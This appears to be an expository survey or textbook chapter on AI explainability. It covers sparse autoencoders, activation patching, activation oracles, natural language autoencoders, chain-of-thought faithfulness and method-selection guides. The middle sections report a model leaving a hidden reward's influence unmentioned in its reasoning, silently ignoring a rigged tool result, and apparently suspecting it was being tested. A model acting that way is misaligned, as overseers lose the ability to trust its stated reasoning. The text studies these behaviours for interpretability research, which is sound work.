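A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: the model stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to recover these directions. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, give these formulas:

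```
code:            c = ReLU(W_enc · (x − b_dec) + b_enc)
reconstruction:  x̂ = W_dec · c + b_dec
loss:            ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the entries in c)
```

Here x is the activation, W and b are the SAE's weights and constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The code c has many more entries than x, one for each feature. The loss grows if the reconstruction is poor or if the code has many nonzero entries or large ones. λ sets how much the code's entries add to the loss.

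Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the SAE has three features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The codes (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both reconstruct the activation exactly. With λ at 0.1, the penalty on the size of the code is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single feature. Training also favours a slightly inexact reconstruction, because lowering the 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the reconstruction error but reduces the penalty by 0.005.

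Nothing in the loss gives a feature a name or requires it to mean anything to people. After training, a person or another language model looks at the passages where a feature is most active and writes a label for what they have in common. Someone can then test the label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this test can't distinguish a label that describes what a feature does from one that describes something correlated with it. For example, a feature that is active on "Dallas", "Houston" and "Austin" might be labelled "Texas" or "big cities in the American South". If the new passages mention no cities outside Texas, both labels predict equally well. The OpenAI researchers who automated the labelling had already acknowledged this limit.

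An SAE therefore belongs in both halves of Tjoa and Guan's scheme. Mathematically, it is feature extraction, and Poché and colleagues list it beside principal component analysis as a way to define concepts. It is also verbal, because the user is shown labels to read. These labels address Tjoa and Guan's complaint that feature extraction can leave researchers with nameless vectors. But the reconstruction error measures only the quality of the code, so a user can't tell from a low error whether the labels are right.

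### Testing a label by changing the model

A stronger test is to change the feature and check whether the model's answer changes as expected from the label. Šekrst and Geld describe an example from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who asked Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed this feature and activated one for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". If the label had been wrong, the model would probably have answered something else.

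The features in this experiment came from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the model's own computations. Šekrst and Geld therefore call the test the best available standard rather than a proof. The researchers measured the effect in the real model, which limits the error a poor imitation can cause, but the features are still the transcoder's. Each prompt also took a great deal of human effort.

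This experiment belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by the causal steps inside it. Researchers can also intervene without any learned features, as in the causal tracing described earlier. Van Duijn and colleagues call it *activation patching* and measure the result like this:

```
           P(patched) − P(corrupted)
effect = ─────────────────────────────
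            P(clean) − P(corrupted)
```

P is the probability of the answer being studied. Suppose that in the clean run, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" at a probability of 0.9. In the corrupted run, the text mentions the Colosseum instead, and the probability of "Paris" falls to 0.1. If copying one component's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run raises it to 0.7, the effect is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. The component carries most of the information that separates the two answers, although another component might carry the same information as a backup.

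To save computation, researchers often start with the gradient estimates of attribution patching and then patch only the most promising components.

Researchers can combine such tests to find a *circuit*, a small part of the network that performs one task. In the best-known case, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They traced the task to 26 attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, and others copy the remaining name into the answer. Researchers check a circuit by disabling everything outside it and testing whether the model can still do the task.

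Tjoa and Guan's sensitivity category covers all of these methods, since each changes something and measures the response. It also covers ordinary gradient heat maps. The category doesn't show whether the researchers first said what a part of the model represents and then tested that claim with a change that could have disproved it.

### Sentences written from activations

SAE labels describe features one at a time, and a user has to combine them. Newer methods train a language model to read a whole activation and write about it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train one that answers questions, such as whether the text behind an activation is positive. The question goes in as ordinary text with a few placeholder tokens in front. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder:

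```
h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖
```

The double bars stand for a vector's length, so the formula keeps the direction of v but rescales v to the length of h before adding it to h. If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 2), the result is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9).

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about hidden instructions given to a model, such as the tone it should adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification datasets. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the place the activations came from.

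The team tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracles had not been trained on activations from such models, and the word didn't appear in the text. The oracles identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On another task, finding a secret instruction, the scores were closer, at 59% and 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best alternative of any kind on three of the four tasks.

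An oracle's correct answer may be uninteresting because the oracle reconstructed the text around the activation and answered from that, as any reader of the text could. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, call this text inversion and name two further problems, invented details and answers too vague to be wrong. They address these problems partly by improving the training questions. A language model splits another model's written reasoning in two and asks about the second half, choosing questions that would be hard to answer from the first half alone. With this and other changes, the score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where guessing would score 0.

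Bauer and colleagues also found a simple way to screen answers. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they sampled ten answers and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained.

Karvonen and colleagues need training questions with known answers, but nobody knows everything an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this need by using two language models. A *verbaliser* turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and a *reconstructor* turns the paragraphs back into an activation. The verbaliser gets a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural language autoencoders*, explains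 that a good reconstruction counts as success because nobody can check directly whether a description is accurate.

The team reports quality as the fraction of variance explained:

```
FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (squared error if the reconstruction were always the mean activation)
```

Both models first learned from summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4. Training on reconstruction then raised it to 0.6–0.8. The models could earn the reward by using a secret code instead of English, but the initial summaries and a penalty for drifting from their style keep the text readable. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in their ordinary meaning.

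Text inversion is a possible worry here too. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) addresses it with three versions of one model, each trained to hide a different word. The paper reports that the same verbaliser, given activations from the same text, produced a different answer for each version. A verbaliser that only reconstructed the text would have given the same answer every time.

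### Are the sentences true?

A good reconstruction doesn't require a true description. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic had released for openly available models. Another language model read only the descriptions and answered questions about the original text. It classified properties such as topic and tense correctly in 79% to 86% of cases, and picked the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Yet the original text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions.

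In one example, the text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gives three other names. A reader and the reconstructor can still learn from the description that the passage is about somebody's real name.

Lek and colleagues' measure is strict, because a description may correctly report something that isn't in the text yet, such as a word the model plans to use. But that can't explain the invented names. When they repeated the training on three models, false or unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, so the trend may depend on the model or the measure. Training didn't remove the problem in either study.

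The verbaliser can also get no reward for true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, always with length 1. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities. But the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four directions. Any guess of length 1 therefore has an expected squared error of 2, with or without the description, so the verbaliser gets no reward for it. Lek and colleagues propose a different reward that accounts for the whole range of remaining possibilities. It limited the growth in unsupported claims while keeping much of the gain in usefulness.

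Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to trust the themes of a description more than its details, and to give more weight to claims that recur over several tokens. They also test descriptions by changing the model's activations. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "grab it" and seemed to plan on "rabbit" before it began the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit references in the description to mouse references, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then switched to a mouse-themed rhyme.

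Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments connect an activation to the output, but deny that the experiments confirm the wording of the description. For example, the claim that Claude suspected it was being tested often appeared in the descriptions. It appeared less often when researchers made the test prompts more realistic. This drop is consistent with Claude suspecting a test, but also with Claude merely representing how artificial the prompt is.

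### A model's own stated reasoning

The most common verbal explanation of a language model is its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. People can read it without a separate program or access to the model's activations.

The extracted phrases that Tjoa and Guan class as verbal must be sufficient for the prediction. A chain of thought isn't guaranteed to be, because the model computes the answer from both the question and the reasoning, and training doesn't force the reasoning to include every influence. The reasoning may affect the answer, because the model takes its own earlier tokens as input, but no formula specifies how much.

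In a small experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show that something a model doesn't mention can influence its answer. The user asked for a random odd integer between 0 and 100, but the model's prior instructions contained a formula that awarded 0.2 points for an even number and nothing for an odd one. Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward.

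Descriptions of the model's activations mentioned a reward. Researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of the activation at one token, averaged the resulting changes and added the average to the model's activation. They repeated this ten times with new descriptions. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector, and every answer was still a number. This supports the view that the reward formula influenced the model's choice, although Šekrst and Geld note that the edit may have acted like a new instruction.

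The experiment shows an omission, since the model gave a number rather than a false reason for it. The researchers also describe the behaviour as brittle, and a toy example can't show how often ordinary reasoning leaves something out. A more realistic case came from an audit of the same model. The researchers gave it an arithmetic problem and a tool for running code, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Tracing its internal features showed that it had relied mainly on an answer it had worked out before calling the tool.

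Other evidence supports the faithfulness of stated reasoning. In their textbook, Van Duijn and colleagues describe a study by Chen and colleagues (2026), which inserted activations from runs where a model reasoned through arithmetic problems into runs without reasoning. This made sufficiently large models significantly more confident in their solutions, but had no such effect on smaller ones. The textbook concludes that the reasoning of larger models is a faithful causal link. That conclusion is a little too strong, because activations can carry useful results even if the accompanying sentences describe them badly.

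Users may find it hard to keep these possibilities apart, given how readily doctors accepted wrong advice that came with fluent text.

### How recent surveys divide the field

Newer taxonomies differ in how they treat these methods. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish four paradigms. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) groups methods for text models by the signal they use. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) covers only models built to be interpretable.

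| Survey | Categories | Sorting principle | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Duijn and colleagues | behavioural, attributional, concept-based, mechanistic | what the method tries to find out, from input–output patterns to internal causes | not discussed, but LIME and SHAP come under behavioural and attributional together |
| Kancharla | attention, gradient, feature attribution, example-based | where the explanation comes from | openly admitted |
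| Gao and colleagues | functional transparency, concept alignment, representational decomposability, explicit modularisation, latent sparsity | how the design makes the model readable | openly admitted |

The four paradigms come closest to ranking methods by the strength of their claims. Behavioural methods map inputs to outputs, and attributional methods measure how much each input contributed to the output. Concept-based methods such as linear probes test what a layer represents, but not whether the model uses it. Mechanistic methods are meant to identify the causes of the model's behaviour. SAEs are hard to place at one level. The textbook treats them as mechanistic, while Poché and colleagues use them for concept-based explanations and call this part of mechanistic interpretability. An SAE feature that nobody has intervened on supports no stronger claim than a probe does.

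Kancharla's groups have the same problem as the older taxonomies, because one method can fit two groups. Integrated gradients, for example, uses gradients and also assigns importance to input features. The attention group covers displays of how strongly each token draws on others, but Kancharla warns that attention weights often don't match how important each token is. Kancharla has no group for SAEs or for descriptions of activations.

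Gao and colleagues' five principles are easier to follow with an example of each:

- **Functional transparency** uses operations that people can inspect, as in the additive models described earlier.
- **Concept alignment** makes internal values correspond to named concepts.
- **Representational decomposability** keeps different kinds of information in separate parts of a representation, for instance one vector for each sense of a word.
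- **Explicit modularisation** sends each input to selected modules, so a user can see which ones handled it.
- **Latent sparsity** trains an ordinary network to leave most of its pathways inactive.

When a model follows several principles, Gao and colleagues classify it by the mechanism that contributes most directly to interpretability. They call interpretability built-in rather than post hoc if the readable components lie on the path to the output, so that changing them changes the answer. Unlike the earlier definitions, this one includes a causal criterion.

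Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, illustrates the criterion. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) inserted a layer of named concepts just before the output, drawing on a library of over 33,000. The score for each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions, though some of these pass through a part that has no named concepts. A user can strengthen or suppress a concept directly. Guide Labs reports that the model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Tjoa and Guan's category of pre-defined models covers the additive layer, but not the transformer that supplies its inputs.

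### Sorting by the part examined and the search

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) proposes sorting interpretability research by the type of causal unit a study examines and the method it uses to search for such units. A causal unit, or *mediator*, is a part of the model through which an input affects the output, such as a neuron, an attention head or a direction in a layer's activations. The paper also aims to help researchers choose between units, which differ in how easily people can interpret them and how much computation they require.

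The table applies these two properties, and Tjoa and Guan's categories, to the methods in this section.

| Method | Tjoa and Guan's categories | Part examined | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with written labels | verbal, feature extraction | directions in a layer | training on reconstruction and sparsity |
| Activation patching | sensitivity | any component, such as an attention head | one component at a time, or gradients first |
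| Activation oracle | verbal | one or more whole activations | questions from the user |
| Natural language autoencoder | verbal, optimisation | one whole activation | training on reconstruction |
| Stated reasoning | verbal | none | none |

The two columns on the right separate four methods that share the label "verbal". They also show that reading a chain of thought doesn't involve examining any part of the model, so a researcher who wants to test it has to choose a part first. The proposal works less well for oracles and autoencoders because a whole activation contains many features, and a sentence about it doesn't identify which ones matter for the answer.

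### Two answers

The old categories have arguably held up. Every method in the table except activation patching produces words, and a user who needs words can look under "verbal". The mathematical categories still apply to most of the calculations. Tjoa and Guan's objections also carry over. They warned that a network that writes explanations is a second black box, and a verbaliser is such a network.

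The opposing argument is that the categories omit the evidence users most need. Readers could at least compare a heat map with the image, although this didn't tell them what the model had used. With a verbal description, they can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they can't check a claim that the model is planning a rhyme or suspects it is being tested in the same way. The main evidence for such a claim is an intervention, and the category "verbal" applies whether or not anyone has carried one out.

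The second argument is stronger for anyone who has to decide whether to believe an explanation, but it doesn't require a new scheme. Tjoa and Guan's tables already record whether researchers tested a method on people. A similar column could record whether anyone changed the part of the model that an explanation refers to, and whether the output then changed as predicted. Each entry would have to cover a single claim rather than a whole method, because a successful test of the "Texas" feature doesn't show that the next feature is labeled correctly.

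## Using the classifications to choose a method

People who need an explanation usually start with a question about a model, such as why it rejected a loan application, and the fourth view of classification starts there too. Whoever chooses the method answers a few questions about what the user wants to know, and the answers lead to a type of method. Labels for scope, display and mathematics matter only where the user's question depends on them.

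### A decision tree of questions

Arya and colleagues built their tree for AI Explainability 360, an open-source toolkit from IBM with eight explanation methods. They expect that a data scientist will usually follow the tree on the user's behalf. It branches like this:

```
One fixed explanation, or a dialogue?
├─ dialogue (interactive)
└─ fixed (static): explain the data or the model?
   ├─ data
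   │  ├─ typical cases
   │  └─ high-level features
   └─ model: one prediction or the whole model?
      ├─ one prediction (local)
      │  ├─ post hoc, by similar cases
      │  ├─ post hoc, by features
      │  └─ self-explaining model
      └─ whole model (global)
         ├─ directly readable model
         ├─ post hoc, by surrogate model
         └─ post hoc, by visualisation
```

The toolkit concentrates on fixed explanations, so the interactive branch has no methods yet. The data branch is for people who want to understand a dataset rather than a model. A program can pick out typical cases or learn high-level features from a collection of images.

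Arya and colleagues illustrate the model branch with a bank that wants to keep as much of its existing approval process as possible. A loan officer is checking the model's recommendation to approve an applicant called Alice. The officer needs to understand one prediction by an existing model, so they take the local and post hoc branches and ask for similar cases. The toolkit's method for this, ProtoDash, selects earlier applicants who resemble Alice and gives each a weight.

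If past officers wrote down their reasons, the loan officer could choose a method from the self-explaining branch instead. TED (teaching explanations for decisions) learns from those reasons and returns one with each decision. But TED trains a new model, so its reasons don't explain the model the bank wanted to keep.

Another applicant, Bob, wants to know why the bank rejected him and what he could change. He also needs a local, post hoc method, but one based on features. The contrastive explanations method (CEM) finds a minimal set of features that is enough for the decision, and features that must be absent for it. For example, Bob's two missed payments might be enough for a rejection as long as he has no guarantor, so finding one could change the outcome.

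A bank executive wants to know whether the recommendations generally rest on sensible factors. This question belongs in the global branch and, because the model is already in use, calls for a surrogate. Arya and colleagues suggest ProfWeight, which uses a neural network to reweight the training data for a simpler model. They describe the reweighting as a way to make the simpler model more accurate, which doesn't guarantee that it imitates the network. They also suggest fitting a short set of rules to the original model's predictions. The rules suit the executive better because the bank can count how often they agree with the model.

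The tree doesn't narrow the choice enough for Bob. Arya and colleagues put saliency maps, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations on the same branch as CEM. But the earlier example of two bank models showed that an applicant can't learn from SHAP whether a higher income would help. Bob needs a method that reports the effect of a change, and picking one from that branch requires knowing the methods' formulas. The tree also has no question about output format, so it doesn't indicate whether Bob will get a chart or a sentence.

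### Several trees and several kinds of user

Speith would build more than one tree of questions. The first question could be whether the system already exists or the team can still design one that is readable from the start. Later questions would concern how a method works or what it returns. Similar questions could recur on different branches, so that one method can serve several purposes. By contrast, he says, no question occurs more than once in the tree by Arya and colleagues. The difference is smaller than he suggests, because their tree includes the choice between cases and features twice, once for explaining data and once for explaining single predictions, and ProtoDash serves both purposes.

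Speith also proposes a bigger change, which is to use separate trees for separate fields. Where lives are at stake, he would leave out some methods, following Cynthia Rudin's argument that high-stakes decisions call for models that need no post hoc explanation. He also considers sorting methods by how faithful their explanations are, and expects model-specific methods to be more faithful because they use the model's internals. That is unreliable as a general rule, since guided backpropagation is model-specific and failed the original randomisation tests.

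Other schemes start from the kind of user. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes domain experts, data analysts and data scientists. It describes a common failure in which engineers hand over a ranked list of influential variables and think they have explained the model. But the people who have to act on the list want to know how a feasible intervention would change the prediction, or whether the data sources are reliable under all conditions.

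To prevent this, Paterakis and colleagues wrote a bank of 112 questions for the three groups, covering the whole workflow from the data to the quality of the finished model. They also propose using a language model to turn the technical answers into text suited to each reader. Like the stories based on SHAP values, this text would need checking for invented reasons.

The user's question narrows the choice of method more than the kind of user does. The loan officer and the bank executive would probably both count as domain experts, but the loan officer needs a local method and the executive needs a global one. The same person can also have different questions at different times, such as a radiologist who checks one scan in the morning and sits on a purchasing committee in the afternoon.

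### One classifier, three questions

Suppose a hospital has a convolutional network that reads chest X-rays and gives a probability for each of several findings, such as pneumonia. The hospital can see the network's activations and its training images, and it doesn't want to replace the network. A radiologist, a developer and an auditor each need an explanation.

| | Radiologist | Developer | Auditor |
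|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | What on this X-ray led to "pneumonia"? | Does the network rely on marks that have nothing to do with disease? | How does the network behave across patients and scanners? |
| **Ruled out by display** | t-SNE plots, layer comparisons, lists of activations | very little | anything that non-specialists couldn't follow in a written report |
| **Ruled out by mathematics** | an additive model, which would replace the network | LIME with image patches, if the artefact covers the whole image | rules or curves for single pixels |
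| **Ruled out by scope** | TCAV scores, surrogates for the whole model | a single heat map as proof | heat maps of individual patients as the main evidence |
| **Candidates** | Grad-CAM with a short text, similar X-rays | heat maps for finding suspects, TCAV, influence functions | error rates by group, TCAV, a surrogate based on readable descriptions |
| **Test still to run** | a reading trial that includes wrong suggestions | adding and removing the artefact | checking errors and surrogate agreement within each group |

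**The radiologist** could get a Grad-CAM heat map, but as Tjoa and Guan warned, it may not answer her question. Pneumonia and a collapsed area of lung might appear in the same place on a chest X-ray. The maps for the two findings would then highlight the same patch, and she still wouldn't know why the network preferred pneumonia. Subtracting one map from the other wouldn't help much, since the result would still show only a location.

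Similar X-rays might help her more, because she can compare them with the new one herself. Tjoa and Guan describe a system for melanoma, a skin cancer, that ranks training images by their similarity to the new image and shows activation maps for the pair. The hospital would have to measure similarity by the network's activations, because comparing pixels would find X-rays that look alike but reveal nothing about the network.

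Both candidates need a trial before use. Tjoa and Guan cite a test of Grad-CAM and SHAP on skin images, which concluded that heat maps needed significant improvement before doctors used them. In the study by Kayser and colleagues, wrong advice did the most harm when it came with text alone, so the hospital's trial should include a text-only condition and cases where the network is wrong.

**The developer** can learn to read almost any output, so the form of display hardly restricts the choice of method. Heat maps are a good first step in looking for artefacts. In one study that Tjoa and Guan describe, researchers laid a network's feature maps over pictures of skin lesions. Some maps matched features of the lesion, while others seemed to capture artefacts that could bias the prediction.

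Suppose several heat maps highlight a letter "P" that technicians put on X-rays from portable scanners. The network may have learned to associate the letter with pneumonia, because portable scanners are used for patients too ill to leave their beds, who are more likely to have it. The developer could collect X-rays with and without the letter and use TCAV to test whether the network is sensitive to it. Influence functions could show whether the training images that most influenced a suspicious prediction also have the letter.

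To test whether the network responds to the letter, the developer pastes the letter onto 200 X-rays that lack it. The network's average predicted probability of pneumonia rises from 0.30 to 0.42. Any pasted object might disturb the network, so the developer also tries a plain patch of the same size, which raises the average only to 0.31. The 0.11 difference between the two is good evidence that the network responds to the letter.

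A result of zero would be harder to interpret, because images from portable scanners may also differ in brightness or in the patient's position, and the network could use those differences when the letter is missing. The flu model had the same problem with two interchangeable symptoms. The developer would have to change the clues together as well as separately.

**The auditor** needs to judge the whole system, and each heat map describes only one patient. A small decision tree could serve as a global surrogate if it were fitted to descriptions that people understand, such as the patient's age, the scanner and the angle of the X-ray. If it were fitted to pixels, its rules would refer to the brightness of a pixel at a certain position, which means nothing to a reader. The tree would show where the network gives high probabilities, but not what it detects in the image.

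It may be best to check the network's accuracy for each type of scanner before examining any explanation. Suppose the network is right for 95% of 900 X-rays from fixed scanners and for 65% of 100 X-rays from portable ones. Its overall accuracy is (855 + 65)/1,000 = 92%, which hides the poor results for the patients who are probably the most ill. The surrogate's agreement with the network needs to be measured for each scanner type as well, because it could be high overall but low for one group.

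### When a true rule is bad advice

A rule can be easy to read and faithful to the model, and still harm patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes one such rule, "has asthma → lower risk". It came from a rule-based system, one of the machine learning methods that a mid-1990s research project tested for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home.

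An example with invented numbers shows how the rule could be true. Suppose 90 of 100 patients with asthma go straight to intensive care, where 5% die, and 25% of the other 10 die. Overall, 7% of the patients with asthma die. In the dataset that Caruana and colleagues later used, 10.86% of all patients died, so asthma would seem to lower the risk of death. If a hospital therefore sent patients with asthma home, their risk would rise from 7% to 25%. The rule describes what happened when most of these patients went straight to intensive care, and a hospital that followed it would stop giving them that care.

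The doctors on the project inferred the missing cause from experience. According to the abstract of *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, they said that these patients were probably admitted at once, possibly to intensive care, and that people with asthma probably notice breathing problems earlier and seek care sooner. If so, intensive care explains only part of the pattern.

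Adding a variable for intensive care, as Tjoa and Guan suggest, would help a doctor understand the data, but the project's goal was to predict risk before admission, when nobody knows whether a patient will go to intensive care. A doctor would have to use the model to estimate the risk without intensive care, but the records contain few patients with asthma who went without it.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. The AUC is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who died than for a random survivor. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma feature.

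The researchers rejected the networks anyway, because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women might also receive especially intensive treatment, and a network might then recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could change its weight for asthma.

Even in a readable model, someone has to recognise such errors. In their later additive model, Caruana and colleagues noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. They suspected the same cause, and would edit these terms only if further investigation confirmed it. An error that matched medical expectations would probably go unnoticed.

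The hospital could not have used any of the classifications to detect the problem with the asthma rule. The rule is verbal, comes from a readable model and correctly describes that model. Before acting on a rule like this, people need to ask how the patients in the data were treated and whether the new decision would change that treatment.

### Explanations for courts and regulators

*Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (Reed, Grieman and Early, 2021) applies Tjoa and Guan's categories to law. Courts and regulators ask what happened and why, and compare the answer with what should have happened. A doctor's wrong diagnosis, for example, doesn't by itself show that she failed in her duty, so a court wants an account of how she reached it. Reed and colleagues call such accounts of machines "Asimov explanations", after Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots have reasons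 that people can follow.

They go through seven categories of method and conclude that no single one can provide what the law needs, although a combination might help. But several of the mathematical categories changed their meaning on the way:

| Category | Tjoa and Guan | Reed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-defined models ("mathematical modelling") | a model whose form comes from a hypothesis about the system | a model that approximates the relationship between an AI's inputs and outputs |
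| Feature extraction | turning data or activations into a few informative quantities | finding the input features that correlate most with an output |
| Optimisation | searching for whatever maximises or minimises a quantity | finding parts of an AI whose outputs resemble those of the whole |

A regulator who asked for "optimisation" could therefore get different things from readers of the two papers. Reed and colleagues also make little use of the categories in the rest of their argument. They focus on whether someone needs the explanation before or after an event, and on how well people understand the system's possible inputs and consequences.

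Before a self-driving car goes on the road, a regulator can examine accident statistics, failures during training and the developer's plans for monitoring. The wrong statistic can mislead the regulator, since a car might have fewer accidents than human drivers but more fatal ones. After a crash, a court needs to know which inputs influenced that particular decision. The user's role doesn't determine whether they need an explanation of one decision or of the system's overall behaviour. A regulator who investigates a single crash needs a local explanation, although Speith cites a suggestion that regulators care less about these than the people affected by a decision do.

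Reed and colleagues imagine a crash in which a car's software first classifies an object as a plastic bag, with a probability of 0.82. As more sensor data arrives, it reclassifies the object as a person, with a probability of 0.91, and brakes too late. A human driver might explain a similar crash by saying that she mistook a pedestrian in a flapping dark coat for a plastic bag. The two explanations have much the same structure, but the software's comes with recorded data, while the driver's depends on her memory even though it sounds more certain.

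They conclude that the law should learn to accept explanations in terms of probabilities. This may suit courts, which already weigh how likely a witness's account is to be true. Such explanations could be harder for the public. Speith cites Tim Miller's review of research on how people explain things to one another, which found that good explanations should not contain probabilities. The injured pedestrian may need a different version of an explanation that is accurate enough for a court.

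### Do guides lead to better choices?

The standards bodies ISO and IEC also published guidance in September 2025, in the technical specification TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*. It describes methods for meeting the explainability objectives of stakeholders including academia, industry and policy makers, so it starts from what people need, as Arya and colleagues do.

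Arya and colleagues support their tree with the imaginary bank, and Speith's trees are still a proposal, so neither paper shows that organisations choose better methods when they have a guide. A fair test would give similar teams the same model and the same users, but give the guide to only some of the teams. Researchers would then compare how well the users decide with the methods each team picked.

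Such a test matters because the published record is a poor basis for recommendations. *Explainable AI applications in the Medical Domain* (Prentzas, Kakas and Pattichis, 2023) reviewed 198 articles on medical decision support. Most of the systems used model-agnostic methods, but very few of the articles reported that physicians took part. A recommender trained on these articles would mostly suggest model-agnostic methods because researchers use them often, with little evidence that they help physicians make better decisions.
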